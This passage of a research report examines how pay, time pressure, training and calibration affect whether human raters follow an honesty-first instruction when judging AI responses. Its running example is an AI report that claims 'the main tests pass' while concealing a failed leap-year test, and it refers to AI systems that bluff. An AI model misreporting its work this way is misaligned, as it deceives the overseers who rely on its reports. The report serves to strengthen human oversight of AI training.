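One remedy is to put the rule beside each item. Rothwell and colleagues tried something similar in a second experiment, in which workers picked out the names of people, programmes, channels and genres in sentences about the media. In one version, each type of name had its own box, with a pop-up note giving its rules and examples. In the other, workers retyped the sentence with tags around the names and had to scroll to the top of the page to read the instructions.

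Only 11% of people failed the entry quiz when the rules were beside the boxes, compared with 45% when the rules were at the top. Accuracy in the task itself was 92% and 89% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance with just 16 workers in one version and 10 in the other. Rothwell and colleagues think the gap would have been wider if the quiz hadn't already removed so many people from the harder version. That's plausible, but the easier version also had people fill in boxes instead of typing tags, which is much easier, so the experiment can't show how much the nearby rules contributed.

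The experiment on building entrances doesn't show whether the instruction must stay visible, because all its participants could see it throughout. A proper test would give two groups of raters the same honesty rule, showing it to one group once at the start and to the other above every pair. It should run long enough for the reminder to become familiar. Rothwell and colleagues cite research by Haider and Frensch showing that people gradually learn to ignore parts of a task that don't affect how well they do. Raters may likewise stop noticing a sentence that appears above every pair, especially if ignoring it has no consequences.

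Another remedy is to test raters before they start. *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with Crowdaq* (2020) describes software that gives annotators instructions, a tutorial and then an exam, and admits only those who pass. People learn how many mistakes they made but get no feedback on individual questions, so they have to learn the task from the tutorial. The software also shows which questions people often get wrong, which can reveal an unclear instruction. The paper doesn't compare the labels of people who took the exam with those of people who didn't.

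For an honesty-first instruction, such an exam should include control pairs as well as concealed failures, so that raters who take "honest" to mean "modest" don't pass. Passing would still show only that a rater can apply the rule when they know someone is checking.

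## Do time pressure and pay per task weaken the instruction?

Time pressure and pay per task probably weaken an honesty-first instruction, but nobody appears to have tested either with such an instruction. The related evidence is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from other annotation work or other fields. People who had to decide within seconds relied less on the wording of rules and judged news headlines slightly less accurately, but time limits did little or no harm in several labelling tasks. Bonuses for accurate work helped when they were large enough and extra effort could improve the work.

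### What checking costs a rater

A rater can tell how confident a response sounds just by reading it, but checking whether it is true takes longer, because the rater has to open the test log, look up a source or run the code. Under a piece rate (pay per completed task), the rater loses money for every extra minute spent checking.

Suppose a company pays raters $0.60 per pair. A rater needs two minutes to read both reports on the date function and pick the better-sounding one, or six minutes if they also open the test log.

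| | Two minutes per pair | Six minutes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs per hour | 30 | 10 |
| Earnings at $0.60 per pair | $18 | $6 |
| Earnings at $15 per hour | $15 | $15 |

Checking the log reduces the income of a rater paid per task by $12 an hour, or two-thirds, but doesn't affect the income of a rater paid hourly. The company could raise the rate to $1.80 per task so that careful raters also earn $18 an hour, but raters who skip the log would then earn $54 an hour.

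The times in the example are realistic for preference labels. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked added only 36 seconds. Marking the sentence that conceals a failure might therefore add little time, but only if raters have already found it.

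Raters also work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories, each about 500 words long, on six qualities. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At $0.60 a pair, the fastest would have earned about $20 an hour and the slowest about $5. The researchers saw no sign of rushing in anyone's pacing, so fast raters aren't necessarily careless.

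Many AI-training jobs pay by the hour rather than per task. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open AI-training roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. But hourly workers still have an incentive to hurry if their employer times the work.

### Worse choices or a weaker instruction?

Raters in a hurry may choose candid responses less often even if the instruction helps them as much as ever. To show that time pressure weakens the instruction, a researcher has to compare its effect with and without the pressure:

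weakening = effect of the instruction with ample time − effect of the instruction under time pressure

With invented numbers, the two possibilities look like this:

| Invented result | Candid wins, neutral instruction | Candid wins, honesty-first instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Time pressure, instruction as strong as before | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
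| Time pressure, weaker instruction | 36% | 43% | 7 points |

Hurried raters in the neutral group chose candid answers less often even without the honesty-first instruction. A company that looked only at raters with the instruction might see the win rate of candid answers fall from 55% to 45% and conclude that the raters had stopped following it.

Time pressure and pay per task probably weaken the instruction somewhat. Even raters who follow it perfectly can act only on the errors they notice, and hurried raters will probably notice fewer.

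A study would need about 1,200 independent judgments in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point weakening in the table. The same calculation applies to a comparison of piece rates with hourly pay.

### Four seconds to apply a rule

An experiment in legal psychology comes closest to showing that haste weakens a written rule. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, asked people whether someone had broken a rule, including in cases where its wording and purpose conflicted. For example, if a school bans phones in class so that pupils pay attention, a pupil who texts friends on a watch defeats the rule's purpose without breaking its wording, while one who looks up a word for the lesson on a phone breaks only the wording.

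The final sample had 359 people, who each judged four short cases. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to answer within 4 seconds or to wait at least 15.

| What the person in the case broke | Said it was a violation: within 4 seconds | Said it was a violation: after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 52% | 67% |
| Purpose only | 43% | 26% |
| Both | 94% | 96% |
| Neither | 7% | 6% |

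People who had to wait followed the wording more closely, but time made no detectable difference when wording and purpose agreed. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people first react to whether the behaviour seems wrong, then rely more on the text as they reflect.

Besides having to wait, however, people in the slower group saw the whole case again on the answer screen and had to explain their answer briefly in writing. Either difference could have drawn their attention to the wording. The published counts also seem inconsistent. For each kind of case, they list 344 quick and 187 slow judgments, a total of 531, although the 359 participants should have given one each.

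A second experiment with 1,204 people makes the result more credible, though it used the same two time conditions. People again relied more on the wording after the wait. For rules whose purpose was easy to guess, they saw breaking the wording as the clearer violation after waiting, but gave at least as much weight to defeating the purpose when answering within 4 seconds.

If a rater's first reaction is to like the polished response, a short pause might likewise give the honesty-first instruction more influence. But the quick reactions in these experiments were moral ones, and moral reactions tend to support an honesty rule. A rater who sees at once that a report is a lie may reject it before recalling the guidelines. Time pressure is a greater risk when the lie is hard to see. We can learn little about that case from these experiments, because participants read every relevant fact before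 the timer started and had nothing to look up.

*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes a more general weakness of time-pressure experiments. Participants can usually spend as long as they like on the instruction screen, so they may do their slow thinking before the timed part begins. Flanagan and colleagues reduced this problem by showing each statement in a case for only five seconds. In a trial of honesty instructions, the company would have to decide whether raters read the rule in advance, as they would at work, or only after timing starts.

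### When time limits do harm

Judging whether news is true is closer to a rater's work than applying a ban on phones. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people judged headlines as true or false with 72.7% accuracy without time pressure and 69.6% with it. Time pressure reduced their sensitivity, or ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from 1.44 to 1.17, but did not change their response bias, or general readiness to call a headline true.

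If the same pattern held under an honesty-first instruction, raters would choose fewer warranted candid responses and more unwarranted hedges. The invented raters at the start of this report who favoured honesty chose the candid response in 55% of matched pairs and the unwarranted hedge in 32% of control pairs. If time pressure reduced their sensitivity by about a fifth, as in the headline experiment, and did not change their bias, those figures would become 53% and 34%, and the gap between them would shrink from 23 points to 19. That loss is modest, but readers in the headline experiment relied on what they already knew. Raters who need to open a log might lose much more sensitivity if they have no time to do it.

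Some experiments found that time limits did no harm or even helped. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, by Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, studied crowdworkers who judged how relevant documents were to a topic. *Crowdsourcing Relevance* (Maddalena, 2017) reports that time limits unexpectedly improved the quality of the judgments across the four experiments. A limit may keep people focused on a task they can do at a glance. Unlike a concealed test failure, a document's subject tends to be obvious from its opening lines, so people can often judge relevance this quickly.

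Image labelling gives a similar result. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) tested three limits on how long crowdworkers could look at each picture, and the workers' accuracy stayed good. The comparison group without a limit had labelled a different set of images, so the study can't measure precisely how much the limits reduced accuracy. Combining several people's answers made up for much of what individuals missed. According to the researchers, combining answers doesn't help if the time limit pushes people towards the same wrong answer. A confident tone could have that effect on hurried raters.

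Extra time also did little in an experiment designed with AI oversight in mind. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges answered questions about a text, and some also read arguments for competing answers. The time limit was initially 60 seconds. After several judges complained that they couldn't finish the arguments, the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions, and later compared 90 seconds with 120. Accuracy rose very little for judges who saw the arguments, and rose most for those who had only the text.

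More time may therefore help raters more when they spend it on evidence than when they spend it reading persuasive prose. We can't tell whether this holds for the convincing falsehoods in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because they gave every judge the same three minutes per question.

Records of how long workers chose to take are harder to interpret. In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (2020), labels were significantly worse when workers spent less than 90 seconds on a task, but spending longer than that made no difference. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), workers judged whether a word matched a database entry. Slower workers did better on some items, worse on others and about the same on the rest. Workers may hurry because they are careless or take a long time because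 they are confused, so neither pattern shows what an employer's time limit would do.

### The amount of pay, the piece rate and the bonus

A company can change how much raters earn, whether it pays them per task, and whether their pay depends on accuracy. Experiments with online workers suggest that these choices have different effects, though none used preference labels.

Mason and Watts (2009) varied pay in two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. People who earned more per task did more tasks but didn't do them any better. Mason and Watts suggest that people on higher pay also came to think their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them.

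*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports a different result, using 1,000 workers on the same site. The workers proofread an article to which the researchers had added 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone earned at least $0.50, and the researchers randomly varied the other terms.

| Terms | Mistakes found, compared with $0.50 and no other terms |
|---|---|
| Another $1 for everyone | 1.3 more (p = 0.036) |
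| Another $1 for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found | 1.3 more (p = 0.042) |
| No bonus, but certain payment for finding a single mistake | 1.5 fewer (p = 0.015) |

Higher pay did improve this work. Ho and colleagues think that workers on ordinary terms fear rejection, since the client can refuse to pay for poor work, and that they take more care when they have more to lose. The drop among workers who knew that one mistake was enough supports this explanation. The researchers suggest that higher pay had less room to improve the work in earlier studies because the task was easy or the instructions made clear how much work was enough.

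If raters also work to avoid rejection, their beliefs about what the company will reject matter as much as the pay. A rater who thinks reviewers check only formatting and speed has little financial reason to open a test log, even if the honesty-first instruction requires it.

There is much less evidence about the piece rate itself. Mason and Watts compared it with a quota, under which people earn money only when they complete a set amount of work. The quota produced better work for less money. Ho and colleagues also cite a well-known study by Lazear, in which workers' performance improved significantly after a car-glass company switched from hourly pay to pay per unit installed. But a company that wants honest labels gains little if raters only get through more pairs. Neither study shows how raters' checking would differ between piece rates and hourly pay, and nobody appears to have compared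 the two for people who judge AI responses.

Bonuses for accuracy have worked better, provided they are large enough. In another of Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiments, a bonus of $0.05 made no real difference, but workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus (p = 0.002). A bonus that required workers to find every mistake that others had found didn't measurably help, perhaps because some gave up.

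*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen social, financial and mixed incentives and found little difference between most of them. This may be because the bonuses were small. According to Ho and colleagues, the performance bonuses were only $0.03 on top of $0.30. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin and colleagues, 2013) found that the size of a bonus had no effect on its own, but all the bonuses it tested were several times the basic pay. Workers did try harder and do better when the bonus rose between two similar tasks, and they tried less hard and did worse when it fell. A company that introduces an honesty bonus and later reduces it might therefore see quality drop.

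Paying for accuracy also works only when extra effort can improve it. When Ho and colleagues had people decide whether pairs of pictures were identical, those who could earn an accuracy bonus did better than everyone else, including those who received the same $1 unconditionally (p < 0.005). But bonuses made no significant difference when workers transcribed handwriting, which they already did with about 95% accuracy, or short recordings of heavily accented speech, where accuracy was only 75%. Workers who took longer did better in proofreading and picture comparison, but not in the two transcription tasks.

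Comparing two reports with the test log at hand resembles the proofreading task, because a rater who keeps looking will probably find the failed test. Without the log, it is more like the accented-speech task, because rereading the same two paragraphs is less likely to reveal the failure, even if a bonus encourages raters to do it. Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial at fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better. A company could run one before it offers a bonus for following the honesty-first instruction. In the experiment by Laux and colleagues, a bonus slowed people down and made them slightly more accurate, which suggests that bonuses can work alongside written rules.

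The form of the bonus also matters, especially on top of a piece rate. Suppose that, for the invented raters paid $0.60 per pair, opening the log raises the share of correct labels from 60% to 90%. A bonus of $0.50 per correct label would give the careful rater another $4.50 an hour and the hurried rater another $9, because the hurried rater still produces twice as many correct labels. A bonus for reaching 80% accuracy would go only to the careful rater, but it would have to exceed $12 an hour for checking to pay more.

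To pay such a bonus, the company also has to know which labels are correct. It could include pairs whose correct answer it already knows, such as reports it has checked against the log. Rewarding agreement with other raters is cheaper, and workers in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment did best when their pay depended on anticipating their fellow workers' answers. But if most raters fall for the confident report, a rater who opens the log and finds the failed test loses money by voting for the candid one.

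### The conditions raters describe

Some raters report working under time pressure, but none of these reports measured whether it changed their labels. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg investigation into contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. Some said they earned as little as $14 an hour and sometimes had only three minutes per answer. Three minutes is less than half the average time annotators spent on a pair of long responses when researchers only logged their time.

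The Nation (2025) reported that workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters support Google's work on Gemini, published a letter in April 2025 demanding better pay parity and job security. GlobalLogic declined to comment. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among US data workers' complaints about their lack of control. Unclear metrics alone could weaken an honesty rule, since raters who don't know how the company scores them can't tell whether checking will count in their favour. Both organisations campaign for these workers, so their report can't show how common such conditions are.

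Responding to a different report about its raters, a Google spokesperson said that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work, according to Android Authority. If so, hurried ratings would not directly train Google's models to sound confident, but they could still make a confident model look better than a candid one when Google compares the two.

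One worker's account shows how timing can distort hourly work too. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes a job on an unnamed AI-training site that included image matching and reviews of AI output. Some tasks had timers, and if Salomons ran over, the system gave the work to someone else. The site also required software that, as Salomons understood it, treated mouse movement as a sign of work. A productivity score below 65% could restrict access to further tasks. Salomons began sliding the mouse around the desk while reading, and eventually stopped accepting tasks that involved long texts or videos. On such a system, a rater who reads a test log without moving the mouse would lose points for doing what an honesty-first instruction asks.

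## Do training and refresher sessions keep raters following the guidelines?

Training can make raters more accurate if they practise on examples and learn the right answers. Some studies still found a benefit two weeks or a month later. A few minutes of instruction helps much less. Most of this evidence comes from staff appraisal and essay scoring, and the rest from annotation tasks other than preference labelling. None of these studies tested whether training makes raters choose candid responses more often.

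### A calibration session step by step

In a calibration session, raters judge shared examples, compare results and agree on how to apply the guidelines. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the software company Salesforce. Three annotators were going to score recorded conversations with an AI customer-support voice agent from 1 to 5 on each of eight qualities, such as pronunciation and audio clarity.

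1. Each annotator scored the same five conversations without seeing the others' scores.
2. The annotators and a moderator went through their disagreements, one quality at a time.
3. They discussed cases where the guidelines were ambiguous and agreed how to interpret them. The scoring descriptions stayed the same, and the team kept only informal notes of what it had agreed.
4. The annotators scored all 209 recordings, each in a different random order.

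For an honesty-first instruction, the shared examples would be pairs of reports. Suppose one report reads "the main tests pass" and leaves out the leap-year failure. One rater calls this concealment, and another calls it a fair summary. After hearing both, the person running the session rules that leaving out a failed test counts as a false statement. The raters then judge a second set of pairs on their own, which shows whether they all apply the ruling. The ruling should also go into the written guidelines so that raters who join later know about it.

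Salesforce's annotators went straight from the meeting to the main batch, so we can't tell how much the meeting helped. Their later scores still differed a good deal. One annotator's average for speech clarity was 3.74 and another's was 4.85. On about half of the recordings, the three clarity scores were more than one point apart. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.15 to 0.08 across the eight qualities.

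Sayyad and colleagues attribute these low values to scores clustering near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to agree about. Clustering does lower alpha, but it isn't the whole explanation. The figure they cite in support, 90.9% for speech clarity, measures how often an AI judge came within a point of the annotators' average, not how often the annotators came close to one another.

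The choice of examples also affects how well calibrated raters appear to be. The recordings included 57 clips the researchers had deliberately damaged, for instance with noise or dead air. The average correlation between annotators on audio clarity was 0.47 with those clips and 0.07 without them. Similarly, raters could agree on a calibration set full of blatant lies but agree much less on subtler ones.

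### Agreement, accuracy and candour

Calibration meetings are usually meant to make raters agree with one another. But raters can agree and still be wrong, and they can choose more candid responses without getting better at recognising honesty.

As a made-up example, suppose raters judge 100 matched pairs, where the candid report should win, and 100 control pairs, where a plain report of success should beat one that hedges without good reason. Before training, the raters guess.

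| Invented result | Candid wins (matched pairs) | Unwarranted hedge wins (control pairs) | Two raters agree | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Raters learn to favour confidence | 10 | 10 | 82% | 50% |
| Raters learn to favour caution | 90 | 90 | 82% | 50% |
| Raters learn to check the test log | 90 | 10 | 82% | 90% |

If raters choose independently, two of them have an 82% chance of agreeing (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) after each of the three kinds of training. A company that tracked only agreement would think all three had worked equally well. If it tracked only candid wins, it would still count a preference for caution as success.

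In *Rater training*, an experiment from personnel selection, teaching people about the standard improved agreement between raters but made them no more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Repeated practice ratings did improve accuracy, and feedback on the practice improved it further. This is probably because an explanation gives everyone the same idea of the standard, but they still need practice to recognise it in a particular case.

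### Gains between two rounds

A company with an answer key can measure raters' accuracy directly. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) had seven graduate students in clinical psychology score AI responses to people seeking mental-health support. The students scored 20 features of each exchange, including how accurate the AI's empathy was and how directive its advice was. Three experts agreed on the correct scores. The students scored one round, attended a workshop about their disagreements and then scored a second round.

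For the six reviewers who stayed on the project, average agreement with the experts rose from 74.2% to 78.8%, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. Individual gains ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 points. The seventh reviewer fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the researchers left that person out of the final panel. This was sensible quality control, but it makes the workshop look more effective. With all seven included, the average gain is 3.8 points.

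Some of that gain might have come without the workshop, since every reviewer had also practiced for a round. The two lowest scorers of the six improved most, which can happen by chance because a more typical round usually follows an unusually bad one. According to the paper's appendix, the two rounds used different sets of conversations, so the second set may also have been easier.

Even after the workshop, the reviewers did worst on yes/no questions, such as whether a response contained potentially harmful validation. They matched the experts on 73.3% of those, compared with 87.3% of scores for the user's own message. "Does this report conceal a failure?" is also a yes/no question, and its simple format won't necessarily make it easy to answer.

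Using the same items in both rounds would keep the difficulty the same but create a worse problem, because people do better the second time they see something. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, showed students the same short film three times and asked which of 155 listed events had happened in it. Students with no training scored 4.8 out of 10 at first, 5.9 four days later and 6.6 after a month. Those trained in observation scored 5.0, 6.0 and 6.4. Because the untrained students improved too, the trained students' gains alone don't show that the training worked.

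To avoid both problems, a company could prepare two sets of report pairs and give half the raters set A first and the other half set B first. It would also need a comparison group that did both rounds without the meeting.

### Short training for crowdworkers

An older experiment with crowdworkers found little benefit from brief training. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a human or by GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Each worker judged five texts. Untrained workers did no better than chance. The researchers then recruited new workers and gave each of them one of three kinds of training.

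| Training | What workers did before the task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50% |
| Instructions | Read which features help, such as repetition and factual errors, and which mislead, such as grammar and style | 52% |
| Examples | Judged three practice texts and saw the answer and an explanation after each | 55% |
| Comparison | Picked the machine-written text from each of three pairs, with the same feedback | 53% |

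Each group had 390 workers. Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement, with an effect size (d) of 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation. That improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The written instructions, which most resemble a new paragraph in a company's guidelines, made no detectable difference.

The examples changed workers' explanations much more than their accuracy. Among the remarks the researchers classified, the share about a text's content rose from 25% to 50%, and the share about its form fell from 47% to 33%. Workers also became more confident, answering "definitely" about 65% of the time instead of 50%. A company that judged the training by raters' written reasons would therefore have overestimated how much it improved their accuracy.

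Part of the improvement came with a greater tendency to label texts as machine-written. The published averages imply that workers with example training caught about 50% of the machine-written texts, up from 36%, but also wrongly flagged 39% of the human ones, up from 35%. Agreement between workers stayed low in every group, and the groups that agreed more weren't more accurate.

These workers had only the text to judge by, and GPT-3's writing may have contained few clues. Raters with a test log have something specific to look for, so training could help them more. The experiment still gives reason not to expect much from three practice items.

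### Learning a standard from scored examples

Longer training has a better record in staff appraisal. In the most widely studied method, frame-of-reference training, raters learn a shared standard for what each quality means and what good and poor performance look like. They then rate a sample of someone's work, and the trainer reveals the correct rating and discusses why theirs differed. Salesforce's meeting had no correct ratings to check against, so the annotators could have settled on a poor interpretation without finding out.

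Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that this training improves accuracy. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues quote an effect size of 0.83 from a 1994 analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt and one of 0.50 from *Rater training revisited*, by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012). The later analysis covered more than four times as many studies, so its smaller figure is the better guide. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

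Roch and colleagues also found that the size of the benefit depends on how researchers measure accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which reflects how well a rater's scores on each quality track real differences between people. This is encouraging for preference labels, because a rater choosing between two responses only needs to tell which is better, without giving each an exact score.

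Teaching raters about their own biases may not improve their ratings. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared several kinds of training among 85 students, who rated an employee's work from a video. The table gives results for the three groups most relevant here before training, just after it and a month later.

| Training | Knowledge of rating biases (out of 10) | Distance from the experts' rating (nine-point scale) |
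|---|---|---|
| Common biases | 2.7 → 7.7 → 7.4 | 0.7 → 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Shared standard | 3.1 → 3.2 → 4.0 | 0.6 → 0.4 → 0.2 |
| None | 3.5 → 4.0 → 4.3 | 0.9 → 0.8 → 0.8 |

The students who studied biases remembered what they had learned, but their ratings came no closer to the experts'. The students who learned the shared standard did rate more like the experts, though they knew little more about biases than before. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had fewer than 20 students, and students were grouped by availability instead of at random. Still, the pattern suggests that a lecture on the dangers of confident wording could teach raters about the problem without improving their choices. They probably need practice on pairs where the confident report is false and pairs where it's true.

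In these researchers' studies of staff appraisal, the "correct" rating is usually a consensus among experts, who can share a bias. Companies labelling reports of coding work have an advantage because they can check reports against the work itself. In the date-function example, they can use the test log to tell which report is true.

Trainees in the appraisal studies, like the people who labelled building entrances, had little reason to want the wrong answer. The results therefore don't show whether practice makes raters willing to mark down an impressive report when they know it hides a failure. The practice pairs also need to resemble the real work, since some of the people trained in the driving game lost the benefit when they moved to a new game.

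### How long training lasts

Several appraisal studies tested people again after a delay. Gorman and Rentsch (2016), in *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*, found that frame-of-reference training still improved ratings after two weeks without use. *Frame of reference rater training issues* likewise reports better accuracy with two weeks between the training and the rating task.

Results over shorter delays are less consistent. Sulsky and Day (1994), in *Effects of Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy Under Alternative Time Delays*, randomly assigned 150 people to full or minimal training. One group watched and rated a performance right after training, a second watched it right after training but rated it two days later, and a third did both two days later. The results varied with the delay and the measure of accuracy. Raters of AI responses normally read and choose in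 one sitting, so the third group is the closest match to raters using last week's training.

Over longer periods, unused skills fade considerably. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on many kinds of skill. They found almost no loss immediately after training but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put the average person at about the 8th percentile of the newly trained. The loss was greater for thinking tasks than for physical ones, and greater for tasks that depend on accuracy than for those that depend on speed. Checking reports against logs takes both thinking and accuracy, so that skill may be especially likely to fade. But raters who work every week get practice, so their skills shouldn't fade this much.

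Raters may drift, gradually changing how they apply the guidelines. In *Problems in stabilizing the judgment process*, Quellmalz (1980) uses "drift" only when raters move away from the agreed criteria within a scoring session, and calls differences between sessions "scale instability." Later researchers often call both drift.

Some rater drift that worries exam boards would not harm preference labels. If a rater becomes stricter and takes a point off every response, the better response in each pair still gets the higher score. Drift is harmful when it changes how much weight raters give to different qualities, for example if they slowly come to care less about a concealed failure and more about a neat layout.

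Evidence from essay scoring suggests that raters' standards can shift over time. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that essay scorers in a large assessment programme became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point on scales spanning hundreds of points. Training a reward model on many labels also evens out individual raters' quirks, but the model would still learn a change in priorities that most raters shared.

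### When to hold a refresher

The closest evidence on timing comes from the GRE, a graduate admissions test whose raters calibrate by scoring sample essays. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied 46 experienced raters who each scored up to 630 essays. The effect of first-day calibration lasted through at least three days of scoring. They concluded that daily calibration may be unnecessary and that less frequent calibration was unlikely to reduce accuracy, though the effect may depend on the type of essay question.

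Time away from the work seems to matter more. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found in *Does the Time between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* that GRE raters were less accurate in live scoring after longer gaps between sessions. Raters who take long breaks may differ from the rest in other ways, so the gap itself may not be the cause. Still, the two GRE studies together suggest giving experienced raters a refresher when they return from a break rather than every morning. New raters, or raters whose honesty rule has just changed, may need more.

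Training sessions take much less time and money than labeling. Badawi and colleagues spent 15 hours and $1,500 on workshops and introducing reviewers to the task, compared with 163 hours and $6,528 on the main annotation. Expert calibration and writing the manual took another 40 hours and $2,500. Much of the work for later refreshers would be preparing new pairs with checked answers, because raters will remember the old ones.

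To test the timing of refreshers on an honesty-first instruction, a company could randomly assign raters to a weekly refresher, a refresher only after breaks, or none. It would mix matched pairs and control pairs with known answers into everyone's ordinary work, without marking them, and compare how each group's accuracy changed over the following months.

The company would need to pool results across raters, since drift in one person is hard to detect. If a rater's share of correct choices fell from 80% to 65%, the company would need about 140 known pairs from before the fall and 140 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At ten hidden pairs a week, that would take 14 weeks before the fall and 14 weeks after. Fourteen raters could supply the same number of judgments in two weeks, but their pooled results would show only a decline that the group shared.

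## Do instructed raters reward honesty or only cautious wording?

The main objection to honesty-first instructions is that they may teach raters to prefer cautious wording without helping them recognise honesty. Nobody appears to have tested this with preference labels. In the closest experiments, from legal psychology, a long official warning about eyewitnesses either made mock jurors distrust both good and bad evidence or left their verdicts unchanged. Two rewritten warnings did help people tell good evidence from bad, so the effect of an honesty-first instruction probably depends on how a company writes it.

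### New Jersey's warning to jurors

Eyewitnesses sometimes identify the wrong person, and jurors tend to trust them too much. In July 2012, New Jersey's courts released an instruction for judges to read aloud to jurors. It explains how memory works and lists conditions that make an identification less reliable, such as stress, poor lighting or a police officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect. It also tells jurors that a witness's confidence may not indicate reliability, much as an honesty-first instruction warns raters not to take a confident statement at face value.

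Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 people a video of a murder trial that hinged on one eyewitness. Some participants saw a version in which the police ran the photo lineup well. The officer didn't know who the suspect was, told the witness that the suspect might not be there, and showed eight photographs. In the other version, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no such warning, and showed only five photographs. The judge then read either New Jersey's eyewitness instruction or a much shorter one modelled on Florida's.

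The warning lowered the conviction rate by 14 percentage points whether the lineup was good or bad. If it had made jurors more discerning, convictions would have fallen mainly when the lineup was bad.

Papailiou and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with very different results. Greene tested the Telfaire instruction, an older and more general warning. Pawlenko and colleagues showed students 24 slides on how to judge an eyewitness.

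| Experiment | What jurors received | Guilty verdicts, strong identification | Guilty verdicts, weak identification | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene | No Telfaire instruction | 41% | 3% | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Greene | Telfaire instruction | 7% | 3% | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| Pawlenko | Standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Pawlenko | Slides | 55% | 16% | 1.12 | 0.43 |
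| Papailiou | Florida-style instruction | 26% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Papailiou | New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 0.17 | 1.26 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages, and a higher c means more reluctance to convict. The New Jersey instruction made jurors more reluctant and barely changed their sensitivity. Greene's jurors lost their sensitivity when they heard the Telfaire instruction. Only the slides greatly increased sensitivity with little change in bias, which is what a company would want from an honesty-first instruction.

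The New Jersey result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The gap between strong and weak identifications was 3 points under both instructions, but each of the four groups had only 80 to 88 people. By the usual formula, the true change in the gap could be anywhere from a 16-point fall to a 16-point rise. Jurors who heard the short instruction didn't distinguish the two lineups either, perhaps because they had reasonable doubt in both versions of the case.

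Papailiou and colleagues consider several reasons why the distrust might have spread to good evidence. Some of the instruction's terms are vague, such as "high levels of stress", which it mentions without explaining what counts as high. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because the two lineups also differed on clear points, such as whether there were at least six photographs. Length may matter too, since the New Jersey instruction took about 15 minutes to read and the other about five. Jurors may also have wondered why the judge would talk so long about mistaken witnesses unless this one was mistaken.

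After reading several pages of guidelines about AI systems that bluff, raters might similarly conclude that the confident response is usually the false one. Asking them whether they understand the guidelines wouldn't reveal the problem. The mock jurors rated their own understanding at about 5.5 out of 6, whichever instruction they heard.

### Later versions of the warning

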